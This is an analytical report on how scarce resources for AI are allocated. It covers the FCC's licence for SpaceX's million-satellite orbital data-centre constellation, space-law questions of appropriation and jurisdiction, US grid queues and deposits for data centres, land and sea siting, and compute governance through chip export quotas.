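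In 2022 several states and astronomical organisations asked the UN's space committee for an expert group to monitor interference from satellites and recommend remedies. The proposal failed in June 2023 for lack of consensus. Michael Byers and Aaron Boley, who had studied the surge in satellite filings, then began promoting a route that no single state can block. The Outer Space Institute's *Astro-ICJ* describes a plan for the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what states must do about light and radio pollution from orbit.

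The legal case depends on treating astronomy as exploration of space. The Outer Space Institute argues that it is, since astronomers explore space by observing it. A satellite operator could reply that the telescope is on a mountain in Chile, and that its own network is the one using space. The astronomers have the stronger argument, because the treaty protects exploration without requiring anyone to leave the ground. But operators have the same freedom to use space, and the court might decide that consulting astronomers and dimming the satellites is enough to satisfy the treaty.

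An advisory opinion would not bind the FCC. *Private companies could ruin the night sky for the entire world* (Pultarova, 2026) reported in July that international space law provides no way to stop a project the FCC approves. By September, astronomers were looking to the court for help against data-centre satellites in particular, partly because national courts can draw on its opinions (Pultarova, 2026, *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth*).

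The closest precedent is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on climate change. It isn't enforceable, but the experts Macnamara (2025) interviewed for *World court climate ruling* expected it to influence judges and negotiators. The court took more than two years to answer the General Assembly's request of March 2023. At that pace, a request made in 2027 would get an answer in 2029, more than two years after the FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites.

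## Data centres in orbit: the first AI claims on a commons

On 25 November 2026, the FCC gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million satellites carrying AI chips, ten months after the company applied. The constellation, called Starmind, is the first of its kind that an American regulator has authorised. Each satellite would be a small data centre with solar panels and radiators. Lasers would connect it to the others and to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, which would pass the results to the ground.

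### Sunlight nearly all the time

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends about a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow, so it must carry heavy batteries or stop working. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of that shadow. It passes near the poles, and the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps it in step with the Sun. An operator can therefore hold a satellite above the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening local time, in what engineers call a dawn-dusk orbit. At 700 kilometres, a satellite in this orbit stays in full sunlight for about nine months of the year, and for the other three it passes through shadow for less than twenty minutes per lap.

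Radar satellites, which need a lot of power, have used dawn-dusk orbits since the 1990s. At any given altitude, only one tilt keeps a circular orbit in step with the Sun, so all dawn-dusk satellites at that height follow one of two rings, travelling north in the morning on one and south on the other. If two operators chose the same altitude and opposite directions, their satellites would meet almost head-on over the equator at about 15 kilometres a second.

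Satellites are hard to cool, even though space is cold, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and they can only radiate it. A radiator at 60°C sheds roughly a kilowatt per square metre, counting both sides. A satellite running 100 kilowatts of chips therefore needs about 100 square metres of radiator, and it also needs about 300 square metres of solar panel. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that Starmind's satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long, about the length of a jumbo jet.

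### What it costs

Free sunlight saves relatively little money. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, most of it for chips. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for it costs about $440 million, less than one per cent of the building cost.

A satellite operator also has to pay for launch. SpaceX assumes 100 kilowatts of compute per tonne of satellite, so each kilogram would supply about 4,400 kilowatt-hours over a five-year life. Launch alone would then cost 11 cents per kilowatt-hour at a launch price of $500 a kilogram, 4.6 cents at $200 and 0.7 cents at $30. Customers now pay several thousand dollars a kilogram.

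Google researchers estimated in November 2025 that orbital power could become competitive at launch costs of about $200 a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. The American start-up Starcloud has been more optimistic, assuming $30 a kilogram in its early estimates, though its chief executive cited $500 in March 2026 (Canales 2026, in the industry briefing *Starmind*).

Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, with estimates for computing in orbit ranging from about 50 per cent more than on Earth to more than three times as much. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's application, but the launch arithmetic supports the same conclusion without the models.

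The better argument for putting data centres in orbit is that it avoids the delays they face on Earth. An orbital data centre needs no grid connection, land, cooling water or local planning approval. A company that has already bought its chips might pay more to switch them on two years sooner. This argument works only if the rockets are ready before new power stations on Earth.

### What SpaceX asked for

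SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to operate orbital data centres at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the rules SpaceX asked the regulator to waive. They were the requirement to join a processing round with rival applicants, the milestones for getting satellites into orbit, the surety bond, and parts of a standard form, including the details of orbital planes. Under the rules then in force, the bond rose to at most $5 million, or five dollars a satellite.

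SpaceX justified these requests by saying it would use little radio, only as a backup for the lasers. It also offered to accept interference from others and cause none. A processing round exists to stop one applicant from shutting others out of a frequency band, and SpaceX argued that an applicant with no priority in the band can't do that.

In March SpaceX sent the FCC a sample layout. About half the satellites, 499,500, would fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator and pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. The other 498,740 would fly in 44 sun-synchronous rings, half of them between 707 and 744 kilometres up and the rest between 967 and 1,002. Each ring would hold more than 11,000 satellites, one every four kilometres, and about two would pass any fixed point on the ring each second.

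### The objections and SpaceX's reply

Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, argued that the application was speculative, that SpaceX was warehousing orbits, and that a "wall of satellites" would obstruct other companies' launches. Viasat raised concerns about interference and congestion. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, asked the FCC to state in the licence that SpaceX gained no rights to particular orbital shells. NASA wanted details of the orbits and the launch schedule, and worried that the lasers might disturb sensitive instruments on other spacecraft.

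On 11 March, five days after the deadline for petitions, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised Amazon, one of the objectors, on X. He wrote that Amazon should attend to the launch deadline it was about to miss "rather than spending their time and resources filing petitions". SpaceX quoted him five days later in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

In that filing, its fullest defence, SpaceX said it had never claimed exclusive access to any shell and that its system would take up only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. The calculation treats each orbital path as a tube one kilometre wide, and 1,544 such tubes do fill about 55 million of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres. But volume is a poor measure of crowding, because every data-centre operator wants the same dawn-dusk rings.

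Collision risk also depends on how many satellites stop responding. SpaceX accused its competitors of "baseless fearmongering" based on unrealistic failure rates. It said that only one of its satellites in orbit was inactive, after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. That is an excellent record, but SpaceX achieved it at lower altitudes, where atmospheric drag soon brings dead satellites down. If one per cent of Starmind's satellites failed in their working orbits, there would be 10,000 dead satellites, about as many as SpaceX now operates. A dead satellite at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries, and it crosses every lower shell on its way down.

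SpaceX answered astronomers more politely. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is almost always in sunlight and passes over places where night is just beginning or ending, so it is easily visible at twilight. SpaceX promised to aim for magnitude 7, slightly too faint for most people to see without a telescope, but added that the FCC had no jurisdiction over brightness. The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) replied that the company had failed to answer environmental concerns and had dismissed them as fearmongering, although SpaceX had used that word about its competitors' collision estimates.

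SpaceX also argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of their decisions, doesn't reach activities outside American jurisdiction, quoting the Outer Space Treaty's non-appropriation rule in support. *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026), from the American environmental non-profit PEER, contests this one argument. Launches and re-entries pass through the atmosphere over some country's territory, so it is odd to treat a million satellites as affecting only space. SpaceX's fallback argument was stronger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already reviews launches, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to license Starlink satellites without an environmental assessment.

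### The order of 25 November

The FCC's Space Bureau rejected the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The order, DA 26-1273, is marked "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), and lowers the altitude ceiling from 2,000 kilometres to 1,002.

The FCC gave SpaceX most of what it had asked for. It licensed Starmind outside a processing round. It required no bond, because new rules don't require one for such systems, but it did set deadlines.

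| Deadline | Years after the licence | Satellites due | Average launched per year since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 7 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 9 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 12 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 14 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

These milestones use the same percentages and intervals as the ITU's for large constellations, but the FCC counts from the licence and the ITU from the filing. Under the FCC's older rules, SpaceX would have needed half its satellites in orbit within six years and the rest within nine. The new schedule requires only one satellite in the first seven years. SpaceX could launch one in 2033 and keep its permission for a million until late 2035. The licence lasts fifteen years from the day the company certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite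 Orbital Data Center Constellation*, so it could run until 2048.

SpaceX is far from being able to meet the later deadlines. It took about seven years to reach the roughly 11,000 satellites it has in orbit. The plan depends on its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice, and regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. At that rate, each launch would have to carry more than 1,700 Starmind satellites to keep the pace required in the final two years of the schedule. SpaceX acknowledges in its share prospectus that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital compute a year would take thousands of annual launches. At 100 tonnes a launch, 145 launches would add about 1.5 gigawatts. According to EconoTimes, Elon Musk has said that SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, could add about ten gigawatts on the ground in 2027.

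It is also unclear whether the FCC could effectively penalise SpaceX for missing a deadline. Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FCC excused Amazon from a launch deadline but imposed a 20-month penalty on its spectrum rights. Starmind has no protected spectrum to lose. The FCC could shrink the licence to the number of satellites in orbit, but SpaceX would lose only permission it wasn't using.

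The debris conditions are a tighter limit for now. SpaceX has a licence for a million satellites, but the FCC accepted its debris plan only for those below 600 kilometres, and the March layout puts nearly all of them higher. The FCC also postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, found that the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canada has three radar satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit about 600 kilometres up.

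SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has launched and how many it has retired, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. These reports will at least show how far the number of satellites in orbit falls short of the number licensed.

The FCC held that any effects on the environment and astronomy lie outside its jurisdiction, Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. In earlier Starlink decisions, the agency had considered such effects and found them too small to need a full review. Astronomers could challenge that kind of finding with better evidence, but evidence about the effects can't overturn a finding that the FCC has no jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and asked the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing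 agency can. Secure World Foundation, a space-sustainability group that praises American commercial innovation, had made a broader request in its *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application*. Smith reports that the foundation wanted a technical review covering launches, re-entries and the cumulative effect on astronomy.

### A radio licence for something that hardly uses radio

The FCC regulates radio, but lasers would carry nearly all of Starmind's traffic, and they require no FCC licence. They need no ITU filing either, because the ITU's radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the lasers' frequencies. The FCC's authority over a million satellites therefore rests on an emergency radio link. If SpaceX could do without that link, the main American check on the constellation might be the FAA's review of each rocket's cargo.

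The ITU's queue for radio frequencies has been the nearest thing to an international rule for allocating low orbits. It didn't allocate physical room, but operators needed frequencies to use an orbit, so controlling frequencies gave some control over orbits. That control is lost when a constellation is connected by laser. SpaceX gave up any claim to protection from interference, which would be a serious loss for an ordinary satellite operator but matters very little for Starmind.

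The licence nonetheless allots orbits in practice. It lets SpaceX operate at six combinations of altitude and tilt. The next American company that wants those altitudes has to explain to the FCC how it will avoid collisions with the satellites there. A foreign applicant doesn't have to ask the FCC, but it has to avoid the same satellites. Nobody compared Starmind with rival plans for the same orbits before the FCC approved it.

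### Rival plans for the same orbits

The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American, and Smith notes that only SpaceX's application has FCC approval so far. Starcloud launched a test satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small language model on it. The company later applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites. In March 2026, Blue Origin objected to SpaceX's application and then applied for 51,600 satellites of its own. Google plans to test its chips on two prototype satellites in 2027. The FCC has said it will decide on the other applications under its usual procedures.

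In China, a government-backed laboratory in Zhejiang and the company ADA Space launched twelve computing satellites in May 2025, the first of a planned 2,800. In November 2025 the Beijing city government set out a plan to build, by 2035, a data centre of more than a gigawatt in dawn-dusk orbit, between 700 and 800 kilometres up. Half of SpaceX's dawn-dusk satellites would fly in the same band, between 707 and 744 kilometres.

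Both plans may shrink or be delayed, and there may be room for both if the operators cooperate. They would have to agree on altitudes and direction of travel, and no institution exists to settle either question. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty gives both governments a duty to consult, but it doesn't specify who must give way.

### Is filling an orbit an occupation?

Article II bars national appropriation "by means of use or occupation", so a state can breach it without claiming title. A critic of Starmind could argue that the constellation amounts to such a breach. The United States authorised it and answers for it internationally under Article VI, so SpaceX's conduct is hard to dismiss as merely private. A ring with a satellite every four kilometres leaves newcomers little room except on the occupant's terms. SpaceX would replace satellites as they wore out and could apply to renew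 the licence, so its presence might never end. Operators have also treated altitude as something to defend. According to SpaceX, Amazon once asked the FCC to keep all second-generation Starlink satellites at or below 580 kilometres, clear of Amazon's own.

SpaceX's supporters have solid answers to the charge of appropriation. The company claims no exclusive right, the United States claims no sovereignty, and anyone may send a spacecraft through an orbital shell if it avoids the satellites. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty guarantees the freedom to use space, and every satellite takes up some room. States have kept geostationary positions for decades by replacing one satellite with another, and few governments have called that appropriation. The equatorial countries that claimed those positions in 1976 got almost no support.

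The comparison with geostationary orbit helps SpaceX less than it seems to, because low orbits have no similar arrangements for physical room. A state holding a geostationary position has gone through the ITU's procedure, other states can share the position by using different frequencies, and every country has an allotment in reserve.

Most of the disagreement is about whether newcomers would still have equally good orbits available. SpaceX's two dawn-dusk bands take up a combined 72 kilometres of altitude. Counting altitude alone, about twenty systems of that size would fit between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, and about seven between 500 and 1,000. But satellites at lower altitudes use more fuel to counter air drag, while those at higher altitudes face worse radiation and longer-lasting debris. The number of systems that could operate safely is probably well below these figures, since each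 system's satellites must climb and descend through the others' shells.

At the end of 2026, the case that Starmind breaches Article II is weak. SpaceX has not launched any Starmind satellites under the licence, and nobody has been turned away. The case would become much stronger if the company filled its rings, a later operator asked for room at a comparable altitude, and SpaceX or the US government refused. A safety zone on the Moon poses the same difficulty, because the first arrival will already have built by the time anyone is refused.

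### Whose law governs a satellite full of chips

It is clearer who has jurisdiction over a satellite than who owns its orbit. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so American courts could order SpaceX to hand over data from a Starmind satellite while it was above Brazil. Brazil could not board the satellite, which would not enter Brazilian territory even though it repeatedly passed overhead.

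A country can have jurisdiction over a spacecraft without having a law that applies to it. American patent law did not expressly cover inventions used on spacecraft until Congress extended it in 1990. SpaceX relies on the same gap in its environmental argument: the United States could regulate what happens on its satellites, but a statute that covers only domestic effects does not do so. American export rules do not count launching an item into space as an export, so a company needs no export licence to put advanced chips into an orbit that crosses China, although it would need one to ship the same chips to China by sea.

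Governments elsewhere keep some control over orbital data centres because they license the ground stations in their territory and can regulate firms that sell AI services to their residents. The European Union's data protection law, for example, covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they process the data. Iran's experience with Starlink shows that a determined operator and willing customers can get round such controls.

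A company might also seek a state with more favourable rules, as operators already do when they file with the ITU through Tonga or Rwanda. This option is more limited for American firms, which need an FAA licence to launch from anywhere in the world. A state also remains liable for damage caused by objects launched from its territory, whichever state registers them.

An international cap on AI training would have to cover these satellites, and inspectors would have trouble checking them. The Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's bases on the Moon, but not satellites in orbit. From the ground, a government could count the satellites and estimate their power from the size of their solar panels, which is more than it can learn from the roof of a data centre on Earth. But it could not tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

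## Electricity and land on Earth

A data centre on Earth, unlike one in orbit, gets its electricity and its site under national law. But the American queues for power have a similar problem to the ITU's queue for frequencies, because a place in line costs little and can be worth a great deal.

### How a data centre gets power

In much of the United States, a regional operator runs the high-voltage grid for many utilities. The largest, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM and five similar operators.

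A developer first tells the local utility how many megawatts it wants, where and by when. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), sent to PJM in June, describes the next steps. The utility notifies PJM of the new load. Engineers, usually working for the companies that own the lines, then study whether the grid can carry the load and what new equipment the grid would need. Most of the cost goes into rates that all transmission customers pay. The states still decide where the data centre may be built and who may sell it electricity.

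PJM has a queue for power stations but not for data centres, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Utilities keep their own lists of requests and send PJM a forecast each year.

A large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, while a grid connection can take years. A developer in a hurry therefore asks several utilities to connect the same project and builds where it gets the first good offer. The duplicate requests lengthen the wait for everyone else, as "paper satellites", which are filed for but may never be launched, do in the queue for orbital slots.

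Phantom data centres also do damage that paper satellites don't, because utilities build lines and buy power for the demand they forecast, while the ITU builds nothing. Households help pay for those lines and that power even if the demand never arrives. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in and around northern Virginia, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

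### Requested and expected load

By the end of 2025, developers had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large loads to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand was about 85 gigawatts. The grid's operator had found that data centres already connected were drawing only about half of what they had requested.

PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres will account for 30 of them. In 2026 it planned to buy 6.8 gigawatts of new generation as a backstop for this growth. The purchase could now be as small as 0.63 gigawatts because utilities have lowered their large-load forecasts, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A backstop covers only the gap between supply and demand, so a fairly modest cut in forecast demand can remove most of that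 gap.

### How many requests are worth making

Suppose a developer wants to build one 100-megawatt data centre and would gain V = $50 million by getting power on time. Each utility it asks has a q = 20 per cent chance of offering that, independently of the others. An extra request helps only if all the earlier ones fail, so the nth request is worth V × q × (1−q)^(n−1). The first is worth $10 million, the second $8 million and the tenth about $1.3 million. The developer should keep filing until the next request would cost more than it is worth. If the fee is $10,000 per request, it should file 31.

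PJM first proposed a realistic deposit for its fast track for new power stations: $500,000 towards studies plus $15,000 per megawatt (Troutman Energy Report, *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track*, 2026). For 100 megawatts that comes to $2 million. If the developer always gets the money back after a year, the deposit costs it only the interest, $200,000 at 10 per cent, and 18 requests are still worth making.

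The number of requests worth making falls to seven if the developer loses the deposit D on every site it doesn't build. Building on a site then also saves its deposit, so the nth request is worth (V+D) × q × (1−q)^(n−1) and costs D plus the fee and interest. The fast track also required applicants to control the whole site. If an option on the land costs $3 million, only four requests are worth making.

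| Cost of each request | Requests worth making if power on time is worth $50 million | If it is worth $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 fee | 31 | 42 |
| Fee and $2 million deposit, always refunded | 18 | 28 |
| Fee and $2 million deposit, refunded only for the site the developer builds | 7 | 18 |
| The same, plus $3 million for control of the site | 4 | 14 |

The probabilities and values are invented, and real developers file fewer requests because staff time costs money and neighbouring utilities often run short together. The last column may be more realistic for AI. A 100-megawatt data centre costs $5 billion or more including its chips, so its owner could easily value early power at $500 million, and a $2 million deposit would do little to deter it. The same deposit could stop a small company from applying.

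In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a rule much stronger than a deposit. New data centres above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the lost requests may have been for real projects that moved to a cheaper state, but a fall of that size suggests that many were never for real projects.

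### The 2026 rules on large loads

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered all six operators to justify their rules for large loads or change them. In its order to PJM, FERC proposed treating a customer as a large load if it needs at least 50 megawatts at one site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC was concerned that PJM's rules did nothing to deter speculative or duplicate requests. It suggested a non-refundable fee, financial commitments or milestones that become stricter as the study proceeds, and a duty to disclose similar requests made for the same customer.

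All six operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November. Gayed (2026) describes them in an investor newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, proposed a $250,000 non-refundable fee. In the $50 million example, the fee would reduce the number of worthwhile requests from 31 to 17. MISO would also make customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause even if they never build, which would probably deter far more requests than the fee.

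FERC had already accepted lower charges from SPP, which runs the grid on the central plains. SPP asks for a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if a more detailed study is needed. FERC found that the deposits would discourage speculation. By the same arithmetic, 21 requests would still be worth making with these deposits, even if the basic study used up the whole $100,000.

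PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes a PJM proposal to study power stations and large loads together in one year instead of two, with financial requirements earlier in the process. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would slow both kinds of connection. Miller works for an association of corporate electricity buyers, whose members want connections quickly, so the objection deserves attention. Any joint study carries the risk that one large project will withdraw and change the results for all the others.

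Several of the proposals let customers connect sooner if they accept interruptions. Under PJM's version, customers must be able to cut their electricity use within five minutes of an order. A customer that fails to do so once loses the service for 120 days, and a second failure ends it. The ITU offers similar terms to latecomers in its queue.

An earlier PJM plan would have cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In March, FERC had also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted a ruling that PJM may refuse loads it cannot reliably serve (RTO Insider 2026, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*). So, unlike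 a commons with no allocator, the grid has several with overlapping powers.

The November proposals were still pending at FERC on 5 December. They are meant for future customers, because FERC told the operators to minimise disruption to existing agreements and allow time to finish those nearly complete. That is fair to companies that have already spent money, but it rewards developers who rush to sign before the new rules begin.

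### Land that governments offer

In April 2025 the US Energy Department listed sixteen of its sites as possible locations for AI data centres. That July it chose four, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and then invited proposals from developers. Developers must pay for construction and arrange their own power, and officials compare their technical plans, finances and readiness to obtain permits. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases. The law on leasing military land generally requires the tenant to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind.

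These contests are more like the FCC's old licensing hearings than its auctions. Officials can consider factors that a price would not reflect, such as whether a developer will add more power than it uses, but the terms depend on who is in office. In January 2025 President Biden ordered that AI developers on federal sites match their electricity use with new clean power. President Trump revoked that order six months later.

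### Local and national pauses

A government can also refuse new data centres for a time. Ireland's grid operator has in effect stopped offering new data centres connections around Dublin until about 2028. In Ohio, a residents' group won approval in 2026 to collect signatures for a constitutional ban on new data centres above 25 megawatts, according to the trade site Energy Central. A proposal in Maine would have blocked data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 while the state studied their effects. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it in April 2026, partly because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill.

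Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and used the pause to design a better way of choosing among them. In 2022 it invited companies to compete for a limited amount of capacity, judging them on energy efficiency and on what they would bring to the economy. It received more than twenty proposals, and in 2023 it gave about 80 megawatts to four of the applicants. A city-state can do this more easily than Ohio can, because a developer rejected in one Ohio county can try the next.

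### Data centres at sea

Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018 and raised it two years later. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. A Chinese company has since installed commercial data centres on the seabed off Hainan. Both sites are close to shore, where ordinary national law applies, but different rules apply further out.

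| Location | Who controls the data centre |
|---|---|
| Within 12 nautical miles of the coast | The coastal state, much as on land |
| From 12 to 200 nautical miles | The coastal state, which has the sole right to authorise installations used for economic purposes |
| Floating on the high seas | The state whose flag the ship flies, or the state that authorised the platform |
| On the seabed of the Area | The state that authorised it. The ISA licenses only mining |

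UNCLOS lists building installations among the freedoms of the high seas, provided the builder has due regard for other users. Only the builder's government or flag state has to grant permission, so a company could choose a flag state with light rules, as mining companies choose sponsoring states. A separate treaty on marine biodiversity, in force since January 2026, requires its parties to assess the environmental effects of activities on the high seas, though each government judges its own projects. The United States has signed that treaty but not ratified it.

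For now, electricity is a bigger obstacle to computing at sea than law is. A platform 400 kilometres from land has no grid to connect to, so it must make its own power. Panthalassa, an American company, is developing floating machines that would run AI chips on wave energy and send the results by satellite. Such a machine would not need a utility or land, but its satellite link would still use frequencies that governments coordinate through the ITU.

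### Which tools carry over to the grid

Milestones should work better on the grid than in orbit, because a utility can see whether a developer has poured concrete and can give the capacity to someone else if it hasn't. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department urged regulators in October to track whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. However, the grid has no single register like the ITU's. PJM now makes utilities ask customers about duplicate requests elsewhere, but a developer that also applies in Texas risks little by giving an incomplete answer.

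Reserving capacity also works better on the grid than in orbit. A hospital or a small factory can use its reserved power immediately, while the holder of a reserved orbital slot needs a satellite first. Interruptible data centres could use any reserved power the holder doesn't need yet.

Auctions could work because grid connections and public land have a recognised owner. Bids would show which developers were serious, and the proceeds could reduce household bills. The main objection is that AI companies can outbid almost everybody, so an auction that reserved nothing for other industries could leave them short. In the United States, the division of authority between FERC and the states would also make an auction hard to arrange.

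The principle of the common heritage of mankind does not carry over to electricity and land on Earth. Someone paid for each power station, and developing countries themselves insisted on national control of resources on land. In 1962, five years before Pardo's speech, they secured a UN General Assembly declaration on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. A government can still share the gains from data centres among its own people through taxes or electricity rates. The nearest precedent for sharing across borders is the levy on minerals from the outer continental shelf. Coastal states got rights in exchange for that levy, but a state that shared its electricity would gain nothing comparable.

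The Antarctic freeze on claims is an even less useful precedent. It dealt with disputed ownership, and nobody disputes who owns a field in Ohio. A moratorium freezes the use of the land rather than claims to it, so its costs begin immediately and grow for as long as the developer has chips waiting for power.

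## Computing power: a manufactured resource

AI chips have undisputed owners, as land in Ohio does. Unlike land, chips are manufactured, so the total keeps growing, and the few countries that make them can decide which others get any. No government has that kind of control over krill, seabed nodules or orbits.

### Who makes the chips and who has them

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, which people cannot copy the way they copy files. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Only a few firms can make the chips.

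Belfield, one of those colleagues, compares the chip industry with the nuclear one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three firms. Nearly all of these firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an AI chip of the most advanced kind, so controls need not affect the chips in phones or cars.

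*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) has the best public count of who holds AI chips. Among the 500 AI supercomputers it lists, the United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. Companies held 80 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese operators had good reason not to disclose their clusters, so China's share is less certain than that of the United States.

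Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, looked at where the big cloud companies rent out AI chips. They sorted countries into a "Compute North", with chips suited to training models, a "Compute South", with chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Deserts", with none. They point out that a state with data centres on its territory is better placed to impose its rules on AI than one without.

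The number of chips is also growing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, or by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

Much of what the four regimes do is therefore irrelevant to chips. A rule against appropriation is pointless for something people already own, and leaving chips unused does not replenish the supply. The lessons that still apply are about how applicants and governments behave. Applicants claim too much when claims are easy to make, companies find small states to act for them, and rules that need everyone's consent to change go out of date. Spectrum offers a further lesson, because idle chips are wasted just as idle frequencies are. Belfield notes that a generation of chips can be out of date within years or even months,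 so a chip can lose much of its value during a year in a warehouse.

### Leaving it to the market

Most compute goes to whoever pays for it, much like spectrum sold at auction. The main weakness of both systems is that rich firms outbid everyone else. With compute, though, the money goes to chip makers instead of a treasury, and no rule limits how much one buyer can hold.

Unlike the supply of spectrum, the supply of chips can grow when prices rise, because high prices give companies a reason to build more factories. This is the best argument for leaving compute to the market. Renting also makes access easier for small users. A university can rent a few hundred chips for a week, whereas geostationary satellites are not rented by the week.

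The market works less well in a shortage, because a chip factory takes years to build. Until new factories open, the supply of chips is nearly fixed, and a chip maker can choose which customers to serve first. This is likely to favor large regular customers.

### American export licences and national quotas

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it extended the controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export office, sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers.

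The top tier was the United States and eighteen allies, whose companies could buy more or less freely. Some buyers had to certify that they would not pass chips on outside the group or rent out access to them there. For orders with more processing power than about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the certificate had to reach the bureau before the first shipment, according to JD Supra. The bottom tier was China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy almost nothing.

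Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of processing power for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A data centre with that many chips would need roughly 70 megawatts, less than a single large site now uses. The quota was the same for India as for Malta, though a government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington.

The quotas had large exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year and chips that went to trusted companies did not count toward them. The rule created two kinds of trusted status, universal and national, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A company from the top tier with universal status could build in quota countries as long as it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. A cloud company with two million chips could therefore have put 140,000 in a country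 whose own quota was 50,000. A local company needed national status to go beyond the quota.

These quotas limited how much a country could buy but did not guarantee it any supply, since it still had to find a seller. In this they differ from the orbital positions that the ITU reserves for every country, which guarantee each one a minimum.

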